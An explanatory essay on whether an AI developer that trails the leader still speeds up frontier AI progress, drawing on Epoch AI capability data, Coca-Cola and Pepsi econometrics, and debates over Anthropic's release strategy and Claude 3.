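# Competitive Pressure Between AI Developers: Does a Rival One Step Behind Still Speed Up the Frontier?

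## What it means for one AI developer to trail another

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, have traded the lead since 2024. Meta and xAI in the United States follow them, as do Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. These companies compete for the same customers, the same researchers and much of the same investment, so what one does affects the others. This influence is usually called competitive pressure. It can affect how fast a company works, when it publishes a system, what it charges and how much testing it does first. Speed and care can change independently. A rival can make a company less careful without leading it to develop any capability sooner, and an earlier launch does not always involve less care.

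The hardest case is the company in second place. A developer that worries about the dangers of advanced AI but wants to work on it directly might promise never to be first. It would let itself match the best system another company has built, but never surpass it. In one sense this developer speeds nothing up, since another company already had every capability it reaches. But the leader may move faster with a rival close behind, much as Pepsi may push Coca-Cola to compete harder. Whether the developer speeds up AI development depends partly on what "first" and "speeding up" mean, and both are less clear than they look.

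### Who is in front

The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including any that only their developers can use. The *leader* is the developer whose best system is the most capable. A *trailing developer* has a less capable best system than the leader but is close enough to compete for the same customers, staff or investors (a university group three years behind would not count). The *lead* is the distance between the leader and the next developer, measured in months or in capability.

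Outsiders can rank only the systems they can test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, warns that the leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models "for safety, commercial, or competitive reasons". When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model as more capable than any it had ever made "generally available", so it may have had a more capable one that it had not released widely. It later suspended access to Fable 5 and a sibling model, Mythos 5, before restoring both. The suspension did not make the models less capable, but customers had to look elsewhere. Sometimes the public gets a more restricted system than the one a few customers use. According to *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a round-up by the technology blog TecAdmin, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Mythos has fewer safeguards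 on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted and to some business customers.

A promise never to be first could refer only to released systems, or it could also cover those still in development. A company could rank second in public while keeping the world's best system unreleased. It could also top the public ranking and still be second overall if a rival were testing something stronger. The leader reacts to what it believes its rivals have, and that belief may rest on rumour, new hires or a guess about when the next launch will come.

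The public ranking with the longest record is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). Epoch AI produces some of the scores itself and takes others from developers and from the people who made the tests. The index puts all the scores on one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, a model's number can shift a little when new models and tests are added. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report their most flattering results, and it relies on its own tests and on independent leaderboards to limit the effect.

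### What "faster" can mean

A rival's progress has a *release date effect* when it prompts the leader to release a finished or nearly finished system earlier than planned. For example, a worried leader might release a finished model four weeks early. The public then gets the model sooner and has four weeks less to prepare, but the company's engineers know no more at that point than they would have anyway.

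Suppose instead that the rival is winning over programmers, and the leader moves staff and computing power from video generation to coding. Inside the company, coding improves sooner than it would have, perhaps by several months, and video generation improves later. People outside the company may not notice until the next launch. It is hard to say whether the frontier as a whole has moved faster.

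A *rate effect* is a lasting increase in how fast capability grows. It happens when rivalry draws more money, people or computing power into AI development, or makes the same people more productive.

Epoch AI found that the best public score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. At 15 points a year, moving one release up by four weeks gives the public about 1.2 points early, a one-time gain that disappears if the next model comes out on its original date. If the leader moves every release up by four weeks, the public stays four weeks ahead of the old schedule but never gets further ahead.

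If rivalry raises the yearly gain by a tenth, from 15 points to 16.5, the extra progress matches that from the early release within about nine months. After five years the frontier is 7.5 points higher than it would have been, which is half a year of progress at the old pace, and the difference is still growing. It would compound if better systems also made their successors quicker to build.

Outsiders can't easily tell the two effects apart in any one year. The index dates each model by its release, so an early launch raises the curve just as a real gain in capability does, and the uncertainty around a single score is larger than either effect. Fable 5, for example, scores 162.5 in a table by Epoch AI, with a 90% range from 159.3 to 165.8. The two effects can also reinforce each other. An early launch brings in revenue sooner, which can pay for more research, and it gives competitors something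 to study.

### Faster than what?

Claiming that a trailing developer speeds up the frontier means comparing the actual world with a *counterfactual*, a world without that developer. There is more than one possible counterfactual.

The effect of a trailing developer on the frontier depends partly on where its staff, money and chips would go without it. They might leave the field, with its researchers taking other work, its investors buying something else, and its chips serving customers who have nothing to do with advanced AI. The leader would then have one competitor fewer, and the field would be smaller. Alternatively, the same people and money might go to another developer, possibly the leader itself. The leader would then face less pressure from behind but might have more resources, and the frontier could move faster. Two people can agree on every fact about the industry and still disagree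 about the trailing developer because they make different assumptions about where its resources would go. The truth presumably lies somewhere between, and differs for staff, money and chips.

The size of a developer's lead also depends on who is second. Among models released by the end of July 2026, Anthropic leads Epoch AI's table at 162.5, followed by OpenAI at 161.7, Moonshot at 157.3 and Google at 154.6. Epoch AI puts the recent pace at 14 points a year, slightly below its earlier estimate. At that pace, OpenAI was about three weeks behind Anthropic, Moonshot more than four months and Google between six and seven. Without OpenAI, Anthropic's lead would grow from three weeks to more than four months, while removing only Moonshot would leave it unchanged.

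This arithmetic is rough. It uses public models, ignores the wide ranges around each score and assumes that everyone else would have built the same things regardless. But it shows that "a trailing developer" is too general a description, because removing the only close rival differs from removing one of several.

### How close the field is

Leads used to last much longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and according to Epoch AI, no public model surpassed it for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the top place. None held it for 100 days, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

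Only some of those 17 changes moved the lead from one company to another. Epoch AI's newer table, which adds Fable 5, also has 17 record-setting models after GPT-4, though not exactly the same 17, because the scores have shifted. In eight of the changes in that table, OpenAI replaced its own model, and in the other nine the lead passed to a different company. The release dates in the table give the following sequence of leaders.

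| Developer | Took the top place with | Date | Days until another developer passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
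| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | still in front at the end of July |

OpenAI held the public lead for about four fifths of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, and each time it lost the lead, it regained it within twelve weeks. Anthropic and Google trailed for most of this period but led for short stretches. Leading and trailing are therefore temporary positions, and how a company acts in one may depend partly on whether it expects to be in the other soon.

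Some changes at the top are also very small. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by about a third of a point, and Fable 5 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by less than one point. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top, and says that several of the leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant increases. It is safer to say that two or three companies were level for much of 2024 to 2026 than that one led by a known number of weeks.

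The same gap in capability also represents fewer months of progress than it used to. Anthropic's Claude 2 came out in July 2023 about 6.7 points below GPT-4. That gap equaled about ten months of progress at the pace of that time, but less than six at the 2026 pace.

The developers of *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading companies. They limit how far a leader could relax, because customers could still turn to their models if every close commercial rival disappeared. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the index. It was six months under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to score higher than the older model. Epoch AI thinks even this may be too short, because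 open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the comparison excludes closed models that companies have not released. Its previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, gives 6 to 7 months for cybersecurity as of October 2026. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models have also trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

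By late 2026 the big three were launching models within days of each other. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, priced 20% below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the model's standard rates 20% below those of the earlier Astra. By TecAdmin's figures, this made the two companies' list prices identical. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November.

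Each company claimed to be ahead on tests it chose itself, but the results don't establish who was first. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 percentage points above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK pointed out that Fable's result covered 113 of the 122 tasks, while Astra's covered all of them. Anthropic's own table shows Fable 5.2 behind Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on at least one test.

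The dates also do not establish that one launch caused another. Eight days is far too short to train a system of this kind, so Anthropic's launch could have changed at most the date, price and choice of comparisons in OpenAI's. If OpenAI did work faster because of Anthropic, it did so months earlier, in expectation of a model it had not seen. A company that had promised to stay second would have struggled to do so that November, because it would have needed to know what two competitors were about to release, how good it was and, to within a few days, when it would come out.

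## The argument that a trailing developer speeds up the leader, and the cola analogy

The basic argument that a trailing developer speeds up the leader comes from ordinary markets. If Pepsi did not exist, Coca-Cola could raise its prices, advertise less and stop improving its products, and most of its customers would have no better alternative. Pepsi can prevent this without outselling Coca-Cola, as long as it is good enough that an unhappy Coca-Cola drinker would switch.

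The same reasoning applies to AI. A leader with no close rival can test a finished model for another three months, or delay training the next one, and lose little. Once a second company has a model that is almost as good, the leader loses customers by waiting, so it hurries. On this view, a promise to stay second does not help much, because a close second still puts pressure on the leader.

The argument circulates among people who follow AI and isn't associated with any one person. Some writers use the cola comparison without the claim about speed. Parekh, in *AI: How Anthropic Zags while OpenAI Zigs*, uses "Coke vs Pepsi" as a label for two large rivals, but thinks it fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well on a closer look.

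Many people who accept the argument welcome its conclusion. The investor Tomasz Tunguz writes approvingly that "competition is essential to keeping the race fast". People who worry about advanced AI often agree that competition speeds up development, but they regret it. Anthropic has made a related argument that American policy should keep Chinese developers well behind, partly to avoid a "destabilizing neck-and-neck race" in 2028.

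### How the pressure could reach the leader

A close rival could make the leader hurry in at least five ways, and not all of them would produce the same kind of speed.

Most directly, customers can leave. In 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* described many insiders moving back to OpenAI's tools for coding and research as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught up with Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The article also mentions speculation that OpenAI had rushed GPT-5.5 out without much polish. If so, that was a release date effect. Inside Retail reports that the rivalry between the two companies' chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, influences how quickly AI tools come out. It quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, head of the AI testing company Arena, who says that whenever Anthropic releases something, "the bet will be that OpenAI is soon to follow and vice versa". This pattern fits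 a release date effect, but it would also appear if the two companies happened to work to similar schedules.

A close rival also shortens the time during which the best model earns unusually high profits. If being ahead is worth an extra $500 million a month, a year's lead brings in $6 billion, and a lead of seven weeks (the recent median) brings in about $800 million. The leader can only regain the extra income by building a better model, so it has a reason to spend more on research. That would be a rate effect. But the next model will also be ahead for only seven weeks, which makes it a less attractive investment. Economists call the extra effort the escape-competition effect, and whether it outweighs the smaller reward depends on the market. Tunguz thinks it does in AI. His examples include a 50% cut in OpenAI's cost of running its models and a new technical design from Moonshot, the Chinese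 developer of Kimi. Both could make AI cheaper to run without making the best model more capable.

The leader may also lose the option to delay. Four weeks of extra testing would have used up about 8% of the 352 days for which GPT-4 stayed in front, but would use up more than half of a seven-week lead. For a single model, this again affects only the release date. It affects the rate of development if the leader had been considering *pacing*, or deliberately developing more slowly than it could so that safety work has time to catch up. A company that gives up a month of pacing in every model generation gets further ahead of the slower schedule it would have chosen each time. Losing the option to delay only matters if the leader would have used it.

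Researchers and investors who think the leader has become slow can also leave, by joining or funding the rival. To keep them, the leader may offer more computing power or try to show results sooner. Showing results sooner is a release date effect. A researcher who moves from one company to the other adds nobody to the field, so for a rate effect, the contest would have to bring in people or money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, for example by pushing up salaries until physicists and mathematicians change careers.

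Investors may be a weaker source of pressure than they seem, since many of them fund both OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV reports a Wired analysis that found roughly 90 investors in both companies, almost 42% of all OpenAI's investors. In September, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the number at 95 or more. The "Coke and Pepsi" analogy can also describe these investors, but it then implies less pressure, because someone who owns shares in both companies gains little when one takes customers from the other. Most of these investors probably hold too little of either company to influence its pace, so their overlap does not show that the rivalry is weak.

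Finally, a second success may attract more entrants. A single successful company could be lucky or too far ahead to catch, but when a start-up founded in 2021 draws level, investors learn that newcomers can catch up. New entrants bring money, staff and chips, so this channel predicts a rate effect, perhaps a lasting one. It is also the hardest to attribute to the company in second place, because the leader's success attracts entrants as well. For instance, other developers had experimented with training models to reason step by step before OpenAI released o1 in 2024, but some observers think large investment in the method came only after OpenAI demonstrated it. If so, the first success drew most of that investment, and a second might have added less.

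### Does Anthropic speed up OpenAI?

People worried about AI risk have argued about Anthropic in these terms since at least 2023, mostly on internet forums. Anthropic is an obvious test case because its founders left OpenAI and said they wanted to put safety first, and their company trailed OpenAI for several years.

One critic argued in 2023 that OpenAI had almost no rival at its level other than Anthropic, since Google had not yet released a serious competitor to ChatGPT. Without Anthropic, the critic thought, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT as it was, and then with a GPT-4 that lacked plugins and a tool for running code. Instead, it had to respond to a version of Claude that could take in 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, at once. The critic guessed that Anthropic's presence over nine months had led to two significant features that would not otherwise have existed, and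 had brought transformative AI three to five months closer.

Most of that estimate rested on a belief that OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. Even if it did, that alone would be a release date effect. The critic answered that early releases compound, because they bring in investment, talent and demand for chips sooner, and AI tools then help to build better AI. In principle, this could turn a release date effect into a rate effect. But the critic offered the three to five months as a rough guess, and most of the compounding would happen in the future, so nobody could check it.

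A milder version of the argument, made after several more companies had entered the field, is that Anthropic still shortens the time to advanced AI a little. Few of the newer companies compete at the frontier, so each one that does adds some pressure to release models sooner and with less care. Even a leader unconcerned about catastrophe has ordinary reasons to hold back a product with bugs or security holes, and those reasons weigh less when a competitor might launch first. People who hold this view may still think that founding Anthropic sped things up considerably at the time. Whether closing it now would slow anything down is a separate question, because by 2026 others could already draw on its staff, methods and example.

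The harshest critics start with the founders' work before Anthropic and call them moderate accelerationists. Amodei helped lead work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. He and several future co-founders also published research on *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's performance improves with more data, computing power and size. The critics say GPT-3 alerted researchers at Google, at Meta and in China to the promise of large language models, though their executives did not commit large sums until after ChatGPT. The founders then set up a competitor and raised billions of dollars.

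This history may be a good reason to doubt that AI progress was inevitable, but much of it concerns OpenAI, which was already ahead when it built GPT-3. That episode shows how a leader can draw others in. The critics' evidence about Anthropic as a trailing developer is thinner. They point to the long input window in 2023, a model that many programmers came to prefer in 2024, and an early agent that could operate a web browser, released in October 2024. They concede that none of these was a major advance on the best systems of the time. These examples resemble rivalry over features, which could influence what OpenAI worked on next without speeding up the frontier as a whole.

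A further argument is that Anthropic makes the race harder to end. If two companies drive it, both have to drop out before it stops, but without Anthropic only one would. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic making OpenAI faster this year. Some people who make it add that fewer competitors would take more care. Each company's chance of winning rises from one in three to one in two when a race between equals has two companies instead of three, so each can expect to benefit more from its own safety work. Two companies would also find it easier to reach an agreement than three.

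The weak point is the assumption that the remaining company stays the same. If OpenAI absorbed Anthropic's staff, customers and chips, it might be harder to stop than the two were separately. Google, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers would also remain. Some people answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) are the only companies pursuing human-level AI effectively, and that the rest mostly follow them. One estimate on that side is that advanced AI would take five to ten years longer if all three stopped. On this view, getting one of them to stop would matter mainly as a step towards stopping the other two. The estimate does not cover how much stopping only one would achieve.

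### What Pepsi did to Coca-Cola

The cola industry gives the analogy mixed support. A smaller rival can get Coca-Cola to launch a product. Royal Crown, which sold far less cola than Coca-Cola or Pepsi, took its sugar-free Diet Rite nationwide in 1962, and Coca-Cola brought out its own diet cola, Tab, the following year. The timing suggests a response, though growing demand for diet drinks gave Coca-Cola another reason to launch Tab. Royal Crown was also first in diet cola, so it is not a clear example of a company that only follows.

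New Coke is a better match. In 1975, Pepsi began the Pepsi Challenge, an advertising campaign built on blind taste tests of the two colas. By 1985, according to The Coca-Cola Company's *History of Coca-Cola*, the company's market-share lead over its main competitor had been slipping for 15 straight years. Coca-Cola then replaced its formula with a sweeter one that had won taste tests with nearly 200,000 people. *New Coke debuts, one of the biggest product flops in history* (2024), an article on History.com, also gives competition from Pepsi as the background to the decision. So pressure from a company still in second place led the leader to change its main product.

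Many customers did not see the change as an improvement. They protested, and the company brought the old drink back that summer as Coca-Cola Classic. The taste tests had measured which drink people preferred when they tried a small sample, but not their attachment to the old one. Pepsi did put pressure on Coca-Cola, but Coca-Cola took 15 years to respond this way and ended up selling the same drink as before.

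Before that, Coca-Cola had rarely changed its product. Young and Levy, in *Explicit Evidence of an Implicit Contract* (2014), found that a 6.5-ounce Coca-Cola cost five cents almost everywhere for over 60 years from 1886. They found only seven changes to the formula in 73 years. Courts or officials forced two of them, which removed the last traces of cocaine and cut the caffeine. Most of the others kept the taste the same when the company changed its sugar supply or its bottling. None was a response to a better drink from a competitor, although Pepsi had been on sale since the 1890s. Young and Levy argue that the company had in effect promised customers a constant drink at a constant price, and feared how customers would react if it broke the promise. It spent between 8% and 17% of its sales revenue on advertising in the years for which they give figures.

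A rival does not guarantee hard competition, either, because two companies can learn not to challenge each other without making an agreement. *Econometric Analysis of Collusive Behavior in a Soft-Drink Market* (Gasmi, Laffont and Vuong, 1992) tested for this with data on Coca-Cola and Pepsi from 1968 to 1986. It estimated demand and costs under several models of how the companies might set prices and advertising, then compared how well each model fitted the data. In some models each company pursued its own profit, while in others the two colluded on prices, advertising or both.

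An earlier thesis on the same industry, Gasmi (1988), in *Econometrics of Duopolistic Games in Prices and Advertising*, shows how the method can work. Its equation for Coca-Cola's sales has this form:

q₁ = a + b·p₁ + c·p₂ + d·√A₁ + e·√A₂

Here q₁ is the quantity of Coca-Cola sold, p₁ and p₂ are the prices of Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and A₁ and A₂ are their advertising budgets. The square roots mean that each extra dollar of advertising has less effect than the one before. If each drink costs k₁ to make, Coca-Cola's profit is (p₁ − k₁)·q₁ − A₁. Profit is highest when the last dollar of advertising brings in exactly one dollar, which happens when √A₁ = d·(p₁ − k₁)/2.

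Suppose instead that the two companies want to maximise their combined profit, and Coca-Cola's advertising takes some customers from Pepsi. They would subtract Pepsi's losses from Coca-Cola's gains when setting Coca-Cola's advertising budget. With invented numbers, if d·(p₁ − k₁) is 10 and the matching loss to Pepsi is 4, √A₁ falls from 5 to 3 and the budget from 25 to 9. Rivalry and collusion therefore produce different patterns in the data, which a statistical test can compare.

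Gasmi and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that the companies colluded. This does not prove that they did, and because the study allowed for collusion on one thing and competition on another, it does not mean that they had stopped competing altogether. But it gives some reason to doubt that Pepsi kept pressure on Coca-Cola throughout those years.

Dhar, Chavas and colleagues (2002), in *An Econometric Analysis of Brand Level Strategic Pricing*, pointed out that the 1992 study used a simple linear equation for demand, which can violate basic principles of consumer choice and so produce spurious results. They used a more flexible equation, with supermarket data on four brands in 46 American cities from 1988 and 1989. The published version, *An Econometric Analysis of Brand-Level Strategic Pricing Between Coca-Cola Company and PepsiCo*, rejects two standard models of price competition,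 one in which each company sets its prices while taking the other's as given, and one in which one company moves first and the other follows. The study left out strategic choices about advertising, so it does not settle whether the companies colluded on advertising.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Competing on price or advertising doesn't improve a cola, and the equation above has no term for a better drink. Cola companies also compete by adding variety. In *The Competitive and Welfare Effects of New Product Introduction*, Xiao (2008) estimated that the arrival of Crystal Pepsi, a colourless cola, raised both companies' profits and consumers' welfare. Consumers gained from having another drink to choose, not from an advance in cola technology. Because cola companies change their recipes only every decade or so, there is little progress for a rival to speed up.

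AI companies compete in these ways as well. OpenAI and Anthropic set identical list prices for their best models in November 2026, and Fortune (2026) described their public quarrel around that year's Super Bowl advertisements, in which OpenAI broke its earlier habit of not naming Anthropic. This kind of rivalry alone might not affect capability. But AI developers can also improve their product by spending more on research, and a better model may help to build the next one, which a cola recipe can't do. The kind of pressure that changed Coca-Cola's advertising budget could therefore advance the frontier in AI, but we can't estimate how far from the cola record.

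Gasmi observed that a company can answer a price cut almost immediately, while an advertising campaign takes much longer to prepare. A new AI model takes longer still, so its developer has to act on what it expects a rival to do. This could make the pressure stronger than in the cola market, since a rumour may be enough to prompt a response. It also makes the pressure harder for outsiders to detect.

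Another difference is that Pepsi spent decades in second place, while AI developers change places within months. Anthropic also passed OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with $11.6 billion against about $6.7 billion, according to Tech Brew's *The frontier race upset*. A leader has more to fear from a rival that could overtake it than from one that seems content to be second, so the argument is somewhat stronger for AI than for soft drinks. It is weaker if the trailing developer has credibly promised never to lead.

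The comparison is least helpful on safety. When Coca-Cola misjudged its customers in 1985, the company itself suffered the damage. Levy and Young (2020) interpret the outcry as a response to a broken promise of constant quality, and *Promise, Trust and Betrayal*, an earlier version of their paper, describes substantial losses of customer goodwill on top of the direct expense. The company had a strong reason to reverse the decision, and it did so within months. An AI developer that rushes out a model may not face the same pressure to correct its mistake. If criminals use the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer first, even if they have never bought anything from the developer. The developer's own customers might be satisfied with the model and see no reason to switch.

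## The argument that a trailing developer adds little speed

A company in second place can put pressure on the leader and still add little speed, because another company might have applied the same pressure or because the second company might also slow development in other ways. *Is there an analysis of the common consideration that splitting an AI lab into two*, a question posted on LessWrong, an internet forum with many readers worried about AI, raises both possibilities. The user who posted it first gives the case for a speed-up, which is that splitting a laboratory turns people who used to cooperate into competitors, who hurry and neglect safety. The user then adds that a competing laboratory was probably inevitable, that two small teams may achieve less than one large one, and that competitors stop publishing their research sooner. Other writers have argued that a second company takes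 investment from the first and makes each advance less profitable.

### Would someone else apply the same pressure?

If Anthropic had never existed, Google, Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies would still be chasing OpenAI. On this view, a new rival can only make the pressure arrive earlier, by however long another company would have taken to reach the same position. The LessWrong question adds that if some competitor was bound to appear, founding Anthropic was good on balance as long as Anthropic cares more about safety than the company that would have taken its place.

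"Others would do it anyway" is a good argument in a crowded field but a poor one when there are only two or three real competitors, because fewer companies could take the trailing developer's place. As an invented example, suppose each rival has a 50% chance of being close enough to worry the leader in a given year, independently of the others. With four rivals, the chance that at least one is close is 94%, and removing one lowers it only to 88%. With two rivals, removing one lowers it from 75% to 50%. Removing a sole rival lowers it from 50% to zero.

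The argument also requires the remaining rivals to be as close to the leader as the trailing developer is. If OpenAI had disappeared in July 2026, Anthropic would still have had rivals, but they would have been far enough behind to give it several months to test a model or delay the next one. The argument is more convincing for Moonshot, because it was not the closest rival.

The argument also becomes weaker when many people rely on it at once. One early investor in Anthropic thinks his critics are wrong to imply that AI would arrive much later without his money. But he accepts that they have a point if he treats his choice as a policy that others who reason like him will also follow. If one of twenty investors declines to invest, the other nineteen may be able to replace the money, but they can't if all twenty decline.

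### Dividing people, money and chips

The second argument is that dividing researchers between companies makes them less productive. The LessWrong question uses the extreme case of every researcher working alone, where almost nothing would get done. A split into two companies is much milder, but they still build separate training systems, learn the same lessons separately, and divide their computing power.

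In a hypothetical example, a laboratory increases the computing power behind its best model fourfold each year, then splits into equal halves. Each half must train its next model with half the computing power, which puts it six months behind where the undivided laboratory would have been. If rivalry then attracts enough investment to raise growth to fivefold a year, each half catches up after about three years and then pulls ahead. A split can therefore slow development at first and speed it up later. The argument for a lasting slowdown depends on the total amount of money and talent staying roughly fixed.

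The same user guesses that rivalry speeds up straightforward engineering, such as training larger models, but slows down the chance discovery of new methods. In that case, a split would bring advanced AI sooner only if larger models are enough to reach it. The user acknowledges that this is an intuition. One objection is that two laboratories can pursue different ideas, while the managers of a single laboratory might choose the wrong idea and stick to it.

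The argument is most specific about investment. *Anthropic AI made the right call* (bhauth, 2024) compares a world in which investors give X billion dollars to OpenAI with one in which OpenAI and Anthropic get X/3 billion each. In the first, OpenAI clearly has the best product and can charge a lot for it. In the second, investors don't know who will win, so they spread their money, and they expect lower profits whoever wins. If there are only two companies, total investment is a third lower in the second case. If another company gets the remaining X/3, the total is the same.

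A reader of the post asked whether this would mean that competition leads to worse products. It doesn't have to, because a company can improve its current product to keep its customers and still have less money for the next one. But the argument works only if investors treat the two companies as alternatives. Others in the debate doubted that Anthropic had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise money. One of Anthropic's defenders conceded that most of the money invested in Anthropic would not have gone to OpenAI. He thought the venture capital would probably have gone to some other AI start-up, and Google's money to Google's own projects. The many investors who backed both companies evidently didn't have to choose, though some of them might have put more into OpenAI if it had been the only option.

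Chips are a better example of a fixed supply, at least for a year or two. If factories are already producing all they can, each chip Anthropic buys is one that another buyer can't have. Over time, the extra orders give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, so Anthropic no longer takes all its chips from other buyers.

### Copying and secrecy

A leading developer that expects rivals to copy its work quickly will expect to earn less from each advance, so it may invest less (economists call this the Schumpeterian effect). Copying from one or two steps behind is also much cheaper than leading. Some industry observers think investors would value the leading companies far more highly if they expected less competition later, and that the companies would then do more research. Others reply that the companies already invest enormous sums despite the competition. Both views can be right,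 because companies that spend heavily now might spend even more if they faced less competition.

The argument is weaker if developers are competing for one large prize instead of the profits from each model. Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck to investors predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (AIwire, 2023, drawing on documents obtained by TechCrunch). A leader that believes this will keep investing even if rivals take most of the profit from its current model, because it wants to be in front when rivals can no longer catch up.

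The LessWrong question suggests that competition leads laboratories to stop publishing capabilities research sooner, which slows down everyone outside the competing laboratories. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a different reason for secrecy, saying that the company generally does not publish capabilities work because it does not want to speed up progress.

Unpublished ideas still spread. Riggs (2024), in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, described how a product can reveal the method behind it. When OpenAI released a GPT model that could insert text into the middle of a document, outsiders wondered how it worked, since these models only predict what comes next. One of them guessed that OpenAI had rearranged its training documents so that the middle section came last. Knowing that something is possible can be enough for a skilled researcher to work out a way to do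 it. Staff who change employers also take ideas with them, and developers of open-weight models publish the models themselves. Secrecy therefore mainly delays trailing companies rather than stopping them. It doesn't directly slow the company that made the discovery, though a longer lead might give that company less reason to hurry.

### Staying behind on purpose

If the leader would feel much the same pressure anyway, a careful company can work near the frontier without doing much harm, as long as it doesn't push the frontier forward itself. Many people believed this was Anthropic's plan.

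Anthropic wanted to be near the frontier for research. It argued in a March 2023 document that some of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It described a trade-off between keeping safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology and keeping the most careful researchers from being stuck with models far behind the best ones. Anthropic did not promise in that document to stay behind the frontier. The closest it came was to describe how it had handled the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022, used for safety research, and began to release only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

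In February 2026, Amodei again said that Anthropic had held Claude back for fear of starting an arms race, and he called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI released ChatGPT before the end of 2022, and the rush Amodei had feared began anyway. Anthropic's restraint delayed the public arrival of a capable chatbot by some months at most, which supports the replaceability argument for release dates. The episode is weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because Anthropic kept training models in the meantime.

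Amodei seems to have given a stronger impression in private than in public. According to commenters on bhauth's post, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away believing in a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, remembered a similar message from talking to Amodei in October 2022. In Gwern's account, Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but would release only second-best models and wait for another company to move first. In podcast interviews, Amodei said more vaguely that Anthropic should not race ahead or build much larger models than others, and that it should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the best.

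Anthropic's employees disagreed about whether the company had made such a commitment. One employee, who had talked to senior staff regularly before joining, had never heard of it. He thought the belief was an honest misunderstanding that had grown as people repeated it. He remembered talk of thinking carefully about when to release models, which he took as strategy, not a promise. A critic replied that another employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022, but the first employee thought this referred to the same loose talk.

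Anthropic's formal policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* published in September 2023, tied the development and release of models to safety measures. A model that crossed certain danger thresholds would require stronger protection, and the policy ruled out using a competitor's dangerous model as an excuse not to provide it. The policy did not require Anthropic to stay behind other developers, so a model that met the safety conditions could be the best in the world.

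### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic announced Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 and advertised its largest version, Opus, as better than its competitors on most common tests. Critics argued that either the claim was true and Anthropic had advanced the frontier after letting people think it wouldn't, or the claim was false and the advertising was misleading. They also argued that a company planning to stay behind its main competitor would be unlikely to tell investors, as the pitch deck did, that the winners would be impossible to catch.

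Defenders pointed out that the advance was small. Opus was compared mostly with the GPT-4 of a year earlier, and a newer version of GPT-4 did better on some of the same tests. A commenter on Miller's *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* (2024) described the claims as advertising based on selected results, and thought Anthropic needed attractive products if its safety practices were to become a standard for others. Miller concluded that employing many people from the effective altruism movement, which worries a great deal about AI risk, had made little difference to the company's decisions. One person who had called the advance insubstantial reconsidered after using the model for a day and finding it noticeably better at coding and mathematics than its scores had suggested.

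Epoch AI's index later put Opus only just above GPT-4. Whether that was a "meaningful" advance depends on what the word means, and nobody had defined it. Earlier models had raised the same problem. Claude 2, for example, could process much longer documents than its competitors but was weaker overall, so whether it was ahead depended on the task.

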